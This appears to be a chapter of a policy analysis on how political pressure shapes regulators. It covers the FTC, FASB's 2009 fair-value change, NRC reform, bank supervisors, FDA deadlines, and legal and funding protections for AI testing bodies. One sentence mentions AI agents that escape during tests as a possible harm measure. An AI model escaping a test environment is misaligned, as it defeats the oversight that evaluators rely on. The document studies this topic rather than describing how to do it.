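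Barry Weingast and Mark Moran argued in 1983 that the FTC had been following legislators' instructions, not acting out of control. Senators on its oversight subcommittee had encouraged ambitious rules in the mid-1970s, but most of them had since left the subcommittee, and their successors wanted the opposite. When a revision takes several years, the politicians who asked for it may be gone before it is finished, and the overseer may then be punished for having obeyed them.

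Congress did fairly well on the children's rule, judged by the four questions used earlier to separate direction from improper influence. It acted in public, gave reasons and changed the law for a whole industry. The Formica clause is harder to defend because everyone knew which case it would end, even though it was written in general terms.

### Three weeks in March 2009

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) is a private body that writes the accounting rules for American companies. During the financial crisis, banks objected to its rules on *fair value*, the price an asset would fetch if sold today. Hardly anyone was buying mortgage bonds, so the few recent sales were at very low prices, and banks that used those prices had to report large losses on bonds they meant to keep.

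At a House subcommittee hearing on 12 March 2009, chairman Paul Kanjorski told Robert Herz, who chaired the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), that Congress would act if the board did not. The threat was credible because members of Congress had just introduced a bill to put accounting standards under a board of senior government officials. Herz said he could have new guidance ready in three weeks. FASB published its proposals within days, gave the public about two weeks to comment, and adopted the changes on 2 April.

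The new guidance gave banks more freedom to disregard prices from forced sales and use their own estimates of a bond's value. When a bond's value fell, a bank that did not intend to sell it, and probably wouldn't have to, now deducted from its profit only the part of the fall caused by borrowers who were unlikely to repay. Two of the five board members voted against this second change.

Suppose a bank paid 100 for a bond that last changed hands at 60. Under the stricter reading of the old rules, it would report a loss of 40. Under the new rules, it might argue that the bond was worth 85, and that only 5 of the resulting loss of 15 was due to borrowers who would not repay. Its profit would then fall by only 5. The other 10 would appear elsewhere in the accounts, where it would not count against the capital that bank supervisors required. A softer accounting standard could therefore make a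 bank look safer to a different overseer.

Some banks adopted the changes straight away, in their accounts for January to March. Citigroup reported a profit of $1.6 billion for the quarter, which would have been roughly $400 million lower under the old rules. Wells Fargo's unrealised losses on securities fell by about $5 billion, which the bank attributed mostly to the new guidance.

Auditors and the SEC kept the same powers to enforce accounting rules. But the change probably made it harder to prove that a bank had overstated its assets, although this would not show up in any count of penalties. An auditor can check a market price in minutes, whereas a bank can defend its own forecast of mortgage defaults for a long time.

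The banks had a reasonable case. Prices from forced sales may reveal little about what a bond will eventually pay, and in December 2008 the SEC had recommended clearer guidance for markets with few buyers. FASB had already put the subject on its agenda in February and planned to finish by the end of June. The congressional hearing seems to have brought the decision forward by almost three months and cut the time for objections, and it may have made the result more generous to banks.

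FASB did not become permanently lenient either. In 2010 it proposed that banks report most of their ordinary loans at fair value too, which would have been stricter than the rules before the crisis. It dropped the proposal the next year after receiving thousands of mostly hostile letters. That reversal was also a response to complaints, but the critics had months to make their arguments, which anyone could read.

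### New rules for nuclear power

On 23 May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, to rewrite its regulations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) says he wants to reduce dependence on foreign technology, lower regulatory barriers and support the domestic nuclear industry. The order gave the NRC nine months to propose new rules and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish them. The NRC must also decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on a licence renewal within 12. Power Magazine's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) explains that these deadlines are enforced through limits on the fees the NRC can recover, so a slow review costs the agency money.

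Three weeks after the order, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair with four years of his term left. Critics considered the dismissal illegal, according to *Resignation of a top US nuclear regulator seen as an attack* (Kaufman, 2025). In July another commissioner, Annie Caputo, announced she would leave a year early to spend more time with her family. Trump had first nominated her, and one analyst called her "very industry friendly". Mark Nelson, a nuclear consultant, thought she had apparently resigned rather than let politics compromise her.

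Nelson and other supporters of nuclear power worried about the pressure because a respected regulator protects the industry. If the NRC has examined a reactor thoroughly, opponents find it hard to stop the project in court. Investors also dislike rules that may be reversed under the next president.

By late 2026 the NRC had finished several rules, but the largest was still a proposal:

| Subject | Position in late 2026 | Main change |
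|---|---|---|
| Optional licensing route for advanced reactors (Part 53) | NRC affirmed the final rule in March 2026 | More weight on calculated risk, less on fixed requirements |
| Mandatory hearings | In force since 15 May 2026 | More flexible procedure |
| Data from government reactor projects | Final rule in October 2026 | Applicants can reuse Energy and Defense Department tests |
| Contested hearings | Applies to proceedings announced from 3 December 2026 | Strict deadlines for hearings and decisions |
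| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Due to take effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December | Fewer reviews by outside experts |
| Main rules on licensing, siting and safety oversight | Proposed in July 2026 | 17 sets of changes in one package |

In March 2026 NRC officials said they were on target to meet the executive order's November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). But when the NRC published its 553-page main proposal, its chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to review the final version around the end of the year or in early 2027, Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports. On that timetable, the most important rule would be late. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) separately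 lists rules that the NRC is still writing but no longer lists under the order. Removing those rules from the NRC's list makes the deadline formally easier to meet.

Some of the changes loosen the text of the rules. Nuclear operators have long had to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which means reducing them where reasonable even when they are already below the legal limit. The draft of Part 53 included this duty for doses to the public from a plant's radioactive releases. Campbell (2026) points out in *Navigating Nuclear* that the final version does not. The NRC replied to critics that its general radiation rules were sufficient. Those rules contained the same duty at the time, so the deletion may change little unless the NRC removes the duty there too. Trump's order told the agency to reconsider the duty.

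The NRC has also narrowed the work of its outside experts. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the advisory committee will no longer automatically receive reactor licence renewal applications or review the NRC's safety research every three years. The committee's chairman supported the change. The commissioners can still request a particular review, but they may be reluctant to, because a review that finds a problem could make them miss a deadline.

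Public comments made some of the rules less drastic. The NRC dropped a proposal to make people who challenge a licence argue their whole case before it decided whether to hear them, and another to restrict representation by non-lawyers, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that, in response to almost 140 comments on the reuse of government data, the NRC added a passage confirming that applicants must still meet every safety requirement.

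Staffing is a more immediate concern. FedScoop describes unusually high departures and a White House budget proposal for 2027 that would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. In May 2026 Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the NRC had lost its most experienced people and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows". The commission had all five members again by early 2026, and in February it announced that it would combine licensing and inspection teams. This should improve communication between them, but a manager under pressure to license a reactor on time may also be responsible for the people who inspect it.

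There is little sign so far that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is punishing fewer breaches. Morgan Lewis, a law firm with nuclear clients, reports that the number of investigations of companies and hospitals that use radioactive materials kept rising into 2025. But most of the new rules came later, and these investigations do not concern reactors. It will also be a long time before anyone can judge the effect by the harm that follows, because a reactor the NRC licensed in 2026 may not start operating until the 2030s.

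The changes also stem from the ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024 with support from both parties. Like Trump's order, it directed the NRC to work faster and consider the benefits of nuclear power. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) cites both the act and the order. Even critics of the dismissals accept that some hearings were unnecessary and could cost a developer more than $500,000. The NRC would therefore have streamlined its procedures without the order, probably more slowly, but the act does not explain Hanson's dismissal.

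### Companies that look ready to fight

*Flexing Muscle* (Gordon and Hafer, 2005), which also covers the NRC, suggests that companies spend money on politics partly to show regulators that they would fight an unfavourable decision. A regulator that notices this may leave them alone, even if no politician contacts it.

Suppose an agency values finding a breach at 5 and expects to lose 8 if the company takes the dispute to Congress. If it sees a 10% chance that a company with no political connections will do so, inspecting that company is worth 5 − (0.1 × 8) = 4.2. If it sees a 70% chance for a company that spends heavily on politics, inspecting that one is worth 5 − (0.7 × 8) = −0.6. The agency therefore inspects the first company and not the second, which then has less reason to be careful.

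Gordon and Hafer built a formal model of this kind, in which big political spenders comply less and the agency nevertheless monitors them less. It also predicts that a company with problems the public can see will spend less on politics. They tested the model on NRC inspections of 63 privately operated nuclear plants and the political spending of the plants' parent companies. The results supported the first prediction strongly and the second more weakly.

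The study's main weakness is that nobody assigned political spending at random. Large power companies spend more on politics than small ones, but they may also have better engineers, and an agency with few inspectors should spend less time at well-run plants. The evidence was weaker for the second prediction, which was meant to help with this problem because good engineering would not explain why a company cuts its political spending after a visible failure. The study also can't easily show that big spenders comply less, because inspectors who visit a plant less often will find fewer of its breaches.

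The result makes the signalling theory plausible, but 63 plants in one industry are too few to settle it. The result does suggest that donors who pay for a campaign like the one against Alex Bores also show every enforcement office that they have money for a fight.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

The strongest evidence that strictness depends on who applies a rule comes from American banking. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; final version 2014) uses this rotation to compare how the two treated the same bank between 1996 and 2010.

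Without the rotation, banks could choose their supervisor by choosing a charter. If careless banks prefer lenient supervisors, a simple comparison of supervisors would confuse differences between the banks with differences between the supervisors. A fixed timetable largely avoids this problem, because a federal examiner is no more likely than a state examiner to arrive just as a bank gets into trouble.

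Federal and state supervisors rate banks on the same scale, from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one in severe difficulty. Federal supervisors made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to 3 or worse. State supervisors made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the rating for management, which leaves the most room for judgement.

After a federal examination, banks also held more capital, admitted to more bad loans and reported lower profits, but they did not lend less. Some began adjusting their accounts in the six months before the federal examiners were due. This would make the two supervisors' ratings look more similar than they were.

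Agarwal and colleagues found that the gap between federal and state ratings was larger in states where more banks failed. A bank whose federal ratings had been much worse than its state ratings was also more likely to get into serious trouble later. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap was associated with about a 40% increase in that likelihood. This fits the idea that lenient supervisors delayed repairs, but Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it because lenient supervisors were not assigned to states at random.

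"Inconsistent Regulators" (2014) found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. The most important factor in their leniency was local unemployment, followed by a shortage of money and skilled staff. An earlier version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), had named regulatory capture as a partial explanation. A supervisor who is lenient with a bank because the town needs its loans does not fit the usual picture of capture, since she may sincerely believe she is serving the public. An official at a British regulator might believe the same when approving a borderline product for the sake of growth.

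CSBS (2012), the association of state supervisors, replied angrily to the earlier version. It rejected the assumption that a harsher rating must be right and pointed out that supervisors solve many problems without a downgrade. It also argued that state and federal examiners constantly share information and often agree on a rating, so their examinations were not independent.

The first objection is a good one, because a downgrade measures severity, and the link with later trouble only partly shows who was right. The second objection is weaker. If examiners agree on ratings in advance, their ratings should be more alike, so cooperation would tend to hide a difference in strictness. The results also held when Agarwal and colleagues left out the larger banks that the two supervisors usually examined together.

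The change to rotation was itself a revision, intended to reduce red tape. Before it, many banks faced both supervisors in the same cycle. Afterwards, the rules for a sound bank were the same, but the stricter supervisor came half as often. These banks then received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans than similar banks whose supervision had not changed.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

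In 1992 Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge drug companies for reviewing their products. In return, the FDA promised to decide on most applications by a deadline, now six months for urgent drugs and ten months for most others. No law forces it to meet the deadlines, but Congress considers how often it has met them each time it renews the fees. By 2008 the fees paid for about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs, so missing too many deadlines would have put many FDA jobs at risk.

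A review deadline does not explicitly favour approval, since the FDA can also meet it by rejecting the drug. But a reviewer with a remaining doubt and two weeks left has to decide whether the doubt is worth a missed deadline. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that everyone notices a missed deadline immediately, whereas a bad approval may not be discovered for years, if it ever is.

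Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) examined 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, 97 of them in the last two months before their deadlines. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, 14% of those 97 drugs later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. The figure for the other 216 was 3%.

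The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published a correction in July 2008. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved close to the deadline and 5% of 226 others. The corrected risk was three times as high, down from almost five times. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five warnings but said the FDA's own records had also missed "a whole bunch".

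Severe problems are rare, so a few warnings can change the result a lot. The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of those 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 11% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The difficulty of the drugs may also explain part of the pattern. Reviewers approve a simple drug early and argue for months about a risky one, so risky drugs are more likely to reach the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this in a 2012 study by matching similar drugs. They again found more safety problems after last-minute approvals, this time over a longer period and using more measures of harm. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines might have cut short discussion of how to warn doctors about a drug's risks.

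FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study still contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they used cleaner data and accounted for more factors, they found no statistically significant link. They were hardly neutral, since two of them had defended the agency in the earlier dispute, but Carpenter also had a published result to defend.

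The evidence that deadlines led to unsafe approvals is suggestive at best. It is much clearer that they affected the timing of the FDA's decisions, since approvals piled up just before the deadline. Even if some of these approvals were mistakes, the deadlines may have done more good than harm. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, and some patients would have died waiting for a drug that worked.

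### How far the comparison with AI goes

The banking study is probably the most relevant to the EU, where national authorities will apply the same rules on high-risk AI in 27 countries. An authority in a region with high unemployment may hesitate to act against a large local employer that uses illegal hiring software, even if nobody asks it to be lenient. Like the federal bank supervisors, the AI Office in Brussels would have less reason to hesitate, although it has to consider trade threats that a local authority can ignore.

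Deadlines could affect AI testers more than they affected the FDA. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug stays off the market until the agency decides. Under the proposed American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the NSA missed the deadline. A tester with an unresolved doubt on the last day would have to choose between an early verdict and none. But the bill allows an extension, and a tester who cannot be blamed for delaying a release may feel freer to report bad news.

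The three cases of pressure during a revision should be read with more caution. They are well known because the threats were public and the regulators gave in, at least in part. A regulator that ignored a hostile hearing and finished its rule as planned would probably attract less attention, so threats probably succeed less often than the famous cases suggest. In each case, the effect on the standard's text is also easier to trace than the effect on enforcement.

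There are too few AI overseers for a study like the one on banks by Agarwal and colleagues, which compared supervisors in almost every US state over 15 years. Only two government institutes regularly test the most advanced models and publish any of their findings, and the AI Office's power to fine developers is only months old. If the Office became more lenient in 2027, a researcher would have trouble separating the effect of a tariff threat from that of a new commissioner, a smaller budget or better behaviour by developers.

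The numbers are also too small to show whether a testing center has become more lenient. Suppose a center examines 20 models a year and wrongly passes 5% of them, or one a year on average. Even if that error rate never changed, the center would pass three or more dangerous models about once every 13 years by chance, and critics would say that it had given in to pressure. The center would have to become far more lenient before anyone could be confident that it had changed, and by then several dangerous models would be in use.

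Models also change faster than banks or reactors. A second examiner visiting a bank a year later finds mostly the same managers and loans, but a developer may replace a model twice in the year after its release. Comparing two AI testers would therefore require both to examine the same version at about the same time and record their results before discussing them. The joint reports of the American and British institutes do not allow such a comparison because they contain only the conclusion both institutes agreed on.

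The hardest problem is that nobody has agreed on what counts as harm from AI. Bank failures have dates and the FDA publishes its black box warnings, so both can be counted. For AI, one researcher might count agents that escape during a test, another cyberattacks that used a model, and a third people whom a hiring program unfairly rejected. An overseer could improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another. Developers also supply much of the information on incidents, so the count may rise because a new law requires them to report more, or fall because they have stopped looking for incidents.

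Inspections and time to action are easier to measure. The AI Office could publish how many models it had evaluated itself, how long it took to follow up an incident report, and how many cases it had closed without action. If it evaluated ten models in one year and two in the next, with the same staff and more incidents, it would at least have to explain the drop, though the figures would not show whether its decisions were right.

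## Job security, funding and publication as protections

Legislators can protect an overseer before anyone threatens it by making its head hard to dismiss, securing its funding for several years, writing its duties into law, or requiring it to publish what it finds. Each of these protections weakens only one kind of threat, and each makes it harder for an elected government to correct an overseer that does its job badly.

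### Protection from dismissal

*Removal protection* is a legal rule that lets a government dismiss an official only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. It lowers p in the earlier inequality, the chance that the official is punished for acting.

Humphrey's Executor was the main American precedent for 90 years. President Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1933 without giving any of the causes the law listed: "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died a few months later, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It reasoned that the FTC worked partly like a legislature and partly like a court, so its members did not have to answer to the president.

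In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of neglect. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case. On 29 June 2026 it ruled against her 6–3. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. He reasoned that these are all executive powers, which the Constitution gives to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses them.

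The court did not decide whether Congress may protect the judges of special courts such as the Tax Court from removal, and it accepted that some offices have no executive power. It also set the Federal Reserve apart because it resembles the early national banks. Accounts differ on how far a second ruling that day, *Trump v. Cook*, protects the Federal Reserve's governors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the court upheld their removal protection. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow and says the administration had failed to let Governor Lisa Cook argue her case. On either reading, an AI regulator has no comparable history to appeal to.

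A federal AI regulator that could write binding rules and fine developers would closely resemble the FTC, so Congress probably could not protect its head from dismissal. Congress has a better chance of protecting the head of a body that only tests models and reports on them, because Roberts contrasted the power to sue with powers that are merely investigative and informative.

Congress could do this by putting the testers under its own authority, like the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The president cannot dismiss the GAO's head, who serves a 15-year term. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it with its own work. But developers would have to agree to give Congress access to their models, and the testers would still depend on other agencies to act on their findings.

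The law is less clear on whether Congress can restrict the dismissal of the US testing center's director. A department appoints the director, and the Supreme Court has twice let Congress protect some officials appointed this way. The Congressional Research Service thinks the new ruling may call those decisions into question. The ruling concerns the president, so state legislatures could still protect the head of a state AI office if their constitutions allow it.

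The ruling also affects existing agencies that enforce laws covering some uses of AI. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) mentions the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against discrimination at work, including discrimination by employers that use biased software to reject applicants.

Even valid protection against removal works slowly. Slaughter waited 15 months for a final answer, longer than many revisions of safety standards take, and would have lost that time even if she had won. A government can also abolish the job. Hungary replaced its data protection supervisor's office with a new authority at the start of 2012, when the supervisor had more than two and a half years left in his term. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that this broke EU law, but by then only about five months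 of his term remained.

Congress can still make dismissals less useful to a president. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members for a decision, or more than a bare majority of votes. If a five-member AI commission needed four members present to make decisions, a president who dismissed two would stop it from deciding anything. That would deter a president who wants the commission to act, but suit one who wants it to do nothing.

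### The Rytr order

The FTC's action against Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing tool, is a test of whether new leadership can reopen a closed case. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of helping subscribers to deceive shoppers with a feature that generated customer reviews. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* describes the case as one of five in a sweep called "Operation AI Comply". The reviews contained specific details that had nothing to do with what the user had typed, and some users had generated hundreds or thousands of them. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the FTC voted three to two to approve an order that barred the company from selling any service for generating reviews.

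In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, try to undo those that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order with Rytr's agreement. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the FTC's first action under the plan. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives mainly legal reasons. In the original complaint, the FTC did not identify any false review that someone had used or claim that Rytr knew of any fraud, and it acknowledged that the tool could help an honest customer write a first draft.

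New leadership with a new policy did reopen a settled enforcement case here, but this is weak evidence that the White House changed any official's mind. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman in 2025, had voted against the order in 2024. He had argued before Trump's election that the order's reasoning would also condemn makers of pencils and typewriters.

The dismissals probably mattered more, because they changed who could vote. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) notes that only two of the five seats were filled by then, both by Republicans, who voted two to zero to vacate the order. Slaughter and Bedoya had been in the majority that approved it. If they had kept their seats and supported the order again, the vote would have tied, and the order would probably have stood until Trump filled another seat.

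The instruction does fairly well on the four questions for separating direction from improper influence. It was public, came with a reason, covered every order and left the choice of cases to the FTC. One reopened case is not enough to establish a pattern, and the FTC said it would continue to pursue companies that use AI to deceive people, citing its January 2025 order against DoNotPay as an example.

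Other developers may still conclude that a settlement lasts only as long as the majority that approved it. A developer under investigation near the end of a president's term would then have a reason to accept strict conditions, wait a year and ask the next commission to cancel them. The chance that a finding becomes moot, q in the inequality, would no longer fall to zero when a case closes.

### Where the money comes from

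A politician who cannot dismiss the head of an overseer may still cut its budget. The three usual sources of money are exposed to different people:

| Source | Threat it weakens | How it fails | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Developers withholding payment | Legislators can retaliate every year | Managers cannot plan long projects |
| Industry fees | Legislators cutting the yearly budget | Income may depend on pleasing those who pay | Small developers may struggle to pay |
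| Multi-year grant | Retaliation between renewals | The threat returns as renewal approaches | Money stays fixed when needs change |

The US testing center's yearly appropriation has stayed at $10 million since fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The $100 million would give the center slightly more funding than its British counterpart. If a specialist cost $400,000 a year including computing, $10 million would pay for 25 specialists and $100 million for 250.

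H.R. 9363 would authorise money for the center, but Congress would still have to appropriate it each year. The center would therefore be as exposed to annual threats to its funding as it is now. A bigger budget could even make such a threat more effective, because the center would have more staff to lose.

Fees from developers could replace the yearly vote. If six developers shared a budget of $100 million equally, each would pay about $17 million, a small sum for a company the size of Google. But if developers paid per model and took part voluntarily, the center would lose a sixth of its income whenever one left because the center had angered it. A compulsory levy based on turnover would avoid this. To avoid rewarding speed, as the drug and nuclear regulators' fees do, the levy should also not depend on meeting deadlines.

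Independent income has not always protected an agency either. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of the yearly budget. In 2025 its acting head, chosen by Trump, declined to request any money for one quarter, and Congress later cut the bureau's funding cap by almost half.

A three-year grant gives politicians one chance to cut an overseer's budget, rather than the three they would get with yearly votes. The British government sets its departments' budgets for several years at a time, which helps the AI Security Institute to plan, but ministers can still move money within the department that houses the institute. A grant protects an overseer best if it does not expire while standards are being revised, because that is when the overseer's work is most likely to meet opposition.

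### Bills that would put overseers into law

H.R. 9363 would give the US testing center the legal basis it has lacked so far. According to MeriTalk, Obernolte argued in January 2026 that it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to start its own agency, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, supported putting the center into law. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 18 June and approved in committee a week later, but lists no further step.

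The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), in the text offered to the committee, would make the center harder to close but would do little to protect its director. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The director "may" publish an evaluation when he or she thinks it appropriate. A director who wanted to publish would have legal support, but the department could still dismiss that director and appoint one who preferred not to publish.

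Other clauses would help more. The White House would have to include the director in interagency discussions of AI policy, which it apparently did not do when it first responded to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. The center's publications would go through the same internal review as those of NIST's laboratories, so an outside demand for changes would at least be irregular. The center could also pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president earns, which might make a later job at an AI laboratory less tempting.

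However, the bill would also bar the center from publishing a company's information without its consent, and bar federal, state and local governments from using that information to regulate the company's related activities. This might persuade developers to share more, but a developer could also make it harder for a regulator to act on proof of a danger by giving that proof to the center. The whole section would expire five years after enactment, so the center would have to ask Congress to renew it, probably at a time when several developers had opinions about its latest results.

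A Senate bill introduced by Brian Schatz and Mark Warner on 24 September 2026 would create a stronger overseer, a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards and penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million for a violation that lasted a year. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reported in October that the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote. Mills mentions neither protected terms for the board's members nor a right to publish. Protected terms would probably not survive a court challenge, because a board with these powers would be using executive power as Roberts defined it. Congress could still require the board to publish its findings.

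In July, Warner had proposed a weaker board in the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026). It would design tests and recommend good practice, while the attorney general enforced the law. Its members would serve terms of up to three years, elect their own chair and vote on replacements for colleagues who left early, so a president would find it hard to fill the board with allies. But a member would have to leave if the Commerce Secretary barred them from seeing classified information, and a secretary could use that clause to remove a member over their opinions without giving that as the reason.

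All these bills lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first. The new Congress, with Democrats controlling both chambers after the November elections, could then take up similar bills. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said she would have supported Obernolte's $100 million, according to FedScoop.

The new majority's most immediate power will be to investigate. Its committee chairs can demand documents and call officials to testify about why the center stopped publishing assessments of American models. They can also write conditions into spending bills, such as requiring the center to publish a summary of every test. Trump can veto such a bill, but he would risk closing other agencies that it funds. A separate law on AI oversight would be harder to pass, because it would usually need 60 votes in the Senate and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds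 vote in both chambers. Congress cannot undo the ruling in *Slaughter* with an ordinary law, because the ruling rests on the Constitution.

### Making findings public

Publication helps outsiders notice when a threat has worked, though it does not prevent threats. A law might require a testing center to release a short summary within 60 days of each test, and specify the few things the summary may omit, such as instructions for an attack. An official who wanted to hide a result would then have to break the law or persuade Congress to change it. The center could still write summaries too bland to warn anyone. Developers that lend their models voluntarily might also stop if the results must be published, so mandatory reports work best when access is mandatory too.

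Where no such duty exists, outsiders can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if an agency refuses. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued over the government's secret framework for testing new AI models and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined in a letter to release key documents. Sean Cairncross, who runs that office, is also among the officials said to have ordered the testing center to stop publishing.

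The refusal does not prove that the documents contain anything embarrassing, since the law exempts classified material and some internal deliberations from disclosure. A lawsuit can still force an agency to explain to a judge why it is withholding a document. But suing is a slow way to get information about a framework that developers already have to deal with. It would be even less useful for getting test results under H.R. 9363, which would exempt whatever companies give the center.

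Inspectors general work inside federal departments, so they can see more than outsiders can. They investigate misconduct and report to Congress as well as to the department's head. An inspector general could ask who told the testing center to stop publishing, read the relevant emails and describe the findings without releasing dangerous details. But in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons the law required. A judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

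If an inspector general does nothing, a staff member may have to speak up. Federal law protects government employees who report lawbreaking, abuse of authority or a serious danger to public safety, but it does not allow them to give classified test results to a newspaper. Employees who face retaliation depend on two small agencies, the Office of Special Counsel and the Merit Systems Protection Board. In early 2025, Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel and a member of the board, which then had too few members for months to decide cases. A federal tester could reasonably doubt whether anyone would enforce her rights in time.

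Outside auditors could be even less independent. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act would require the GAO to report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the AI industry. Since the GAO answers to Congress, a president could not easily stop such a report.

### The AI Office and the national authorities

The EU's AI Act sets stricter independence rules for national authorities than for the AI Office. Article 70 requires the authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and requires governments to give them enough money and staff. The AI Office is part of the Commission. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so a French or German minister is not allowed to give the Office orders. The treaties do not protect the Office from the Commission's own priorities, such as trade with the United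 States.

The national authorities may be less secure than Article 70 suggests, because it does not say how long their heads serve or when a government may dismiss them. Under the EU's data protection law, a government may dismiss a member of a data protection authority only for serious misconduct or if the member no longer qualifies for the job. If a country gives its AI Act duties to that authority, the members who oversee AI have this protection too, whereas officials in an ordinary ministry department may have little beyond Article 70's general requirement of independence.

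Moving the AI Office out of the Commission into a separate agency would make it harder for trade officials to delay a case. The move would also take years, require new legislation and probably leave the Office with less influence over the commissioners who write the next set of rules.

### Who answers for an independent overseer

Roberts objects to independent agencies partly because voters cannot hold them to account. If the president controls an agency, people know whom to blame when it fails and can vote against him. Roberts also doubts that these agencies are independent of politics, because he thinks an official the president cannot dismiss will pay more attention to Congress, which controls the agency's budget. He supports this with a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice, who joined the dissent in *Slaughter*.

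The three dissenting justices replied that the Constitution does not mention dismissal and that Congress had relied on independent agencies since 1887. They also asked why only the Federal Reserve should be exempt from the rule. Neil Gorsuch agreed with Roberts but said that Congress might never have given the agencies such broad powers if it had known that presidents would control them, and that it may now need a two-thirds majority to take those powers back.

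The argument that presidential control makes AI overseers accountable to voters is strongest when the president's instructions are public. Voters cannot hold anyone responsible for a halt in publication if they know about it only from unnamed officials. An overseer that the White House can both dismiss and silence has lost its independence without becoming more accountable. The EU's Court of Justice took a middle position in a 2010 case about German data protection authorities. It held that they had to be free from government supervision, but that parliaments could still choose their heads, define their powers and require them to report.

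A second objection is that job security also protects officials who should be removed. Suppose the head of an AI regulator spends the first four years of a seven-year term doing favours for a laboratory she hopes to join. A new government elected to clean up the industry would have to prove neglect of duty to remove her, or wait three years for her term to end. Staggered terms on a board reduce this problem because the government can replace one or two members each year, although a captured majority could still keep control for a while. Publication also helps, since evidence of neglect is easier to find in reports than in private conversations.

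There is little evidence on how often this happens. Leaver's results suggest that longer terms made American utility commissioners bolder. But those commissioners hold hearings and publish their decisions, so someone who tests AI systems in secret might behave quite differently, even with a long term.

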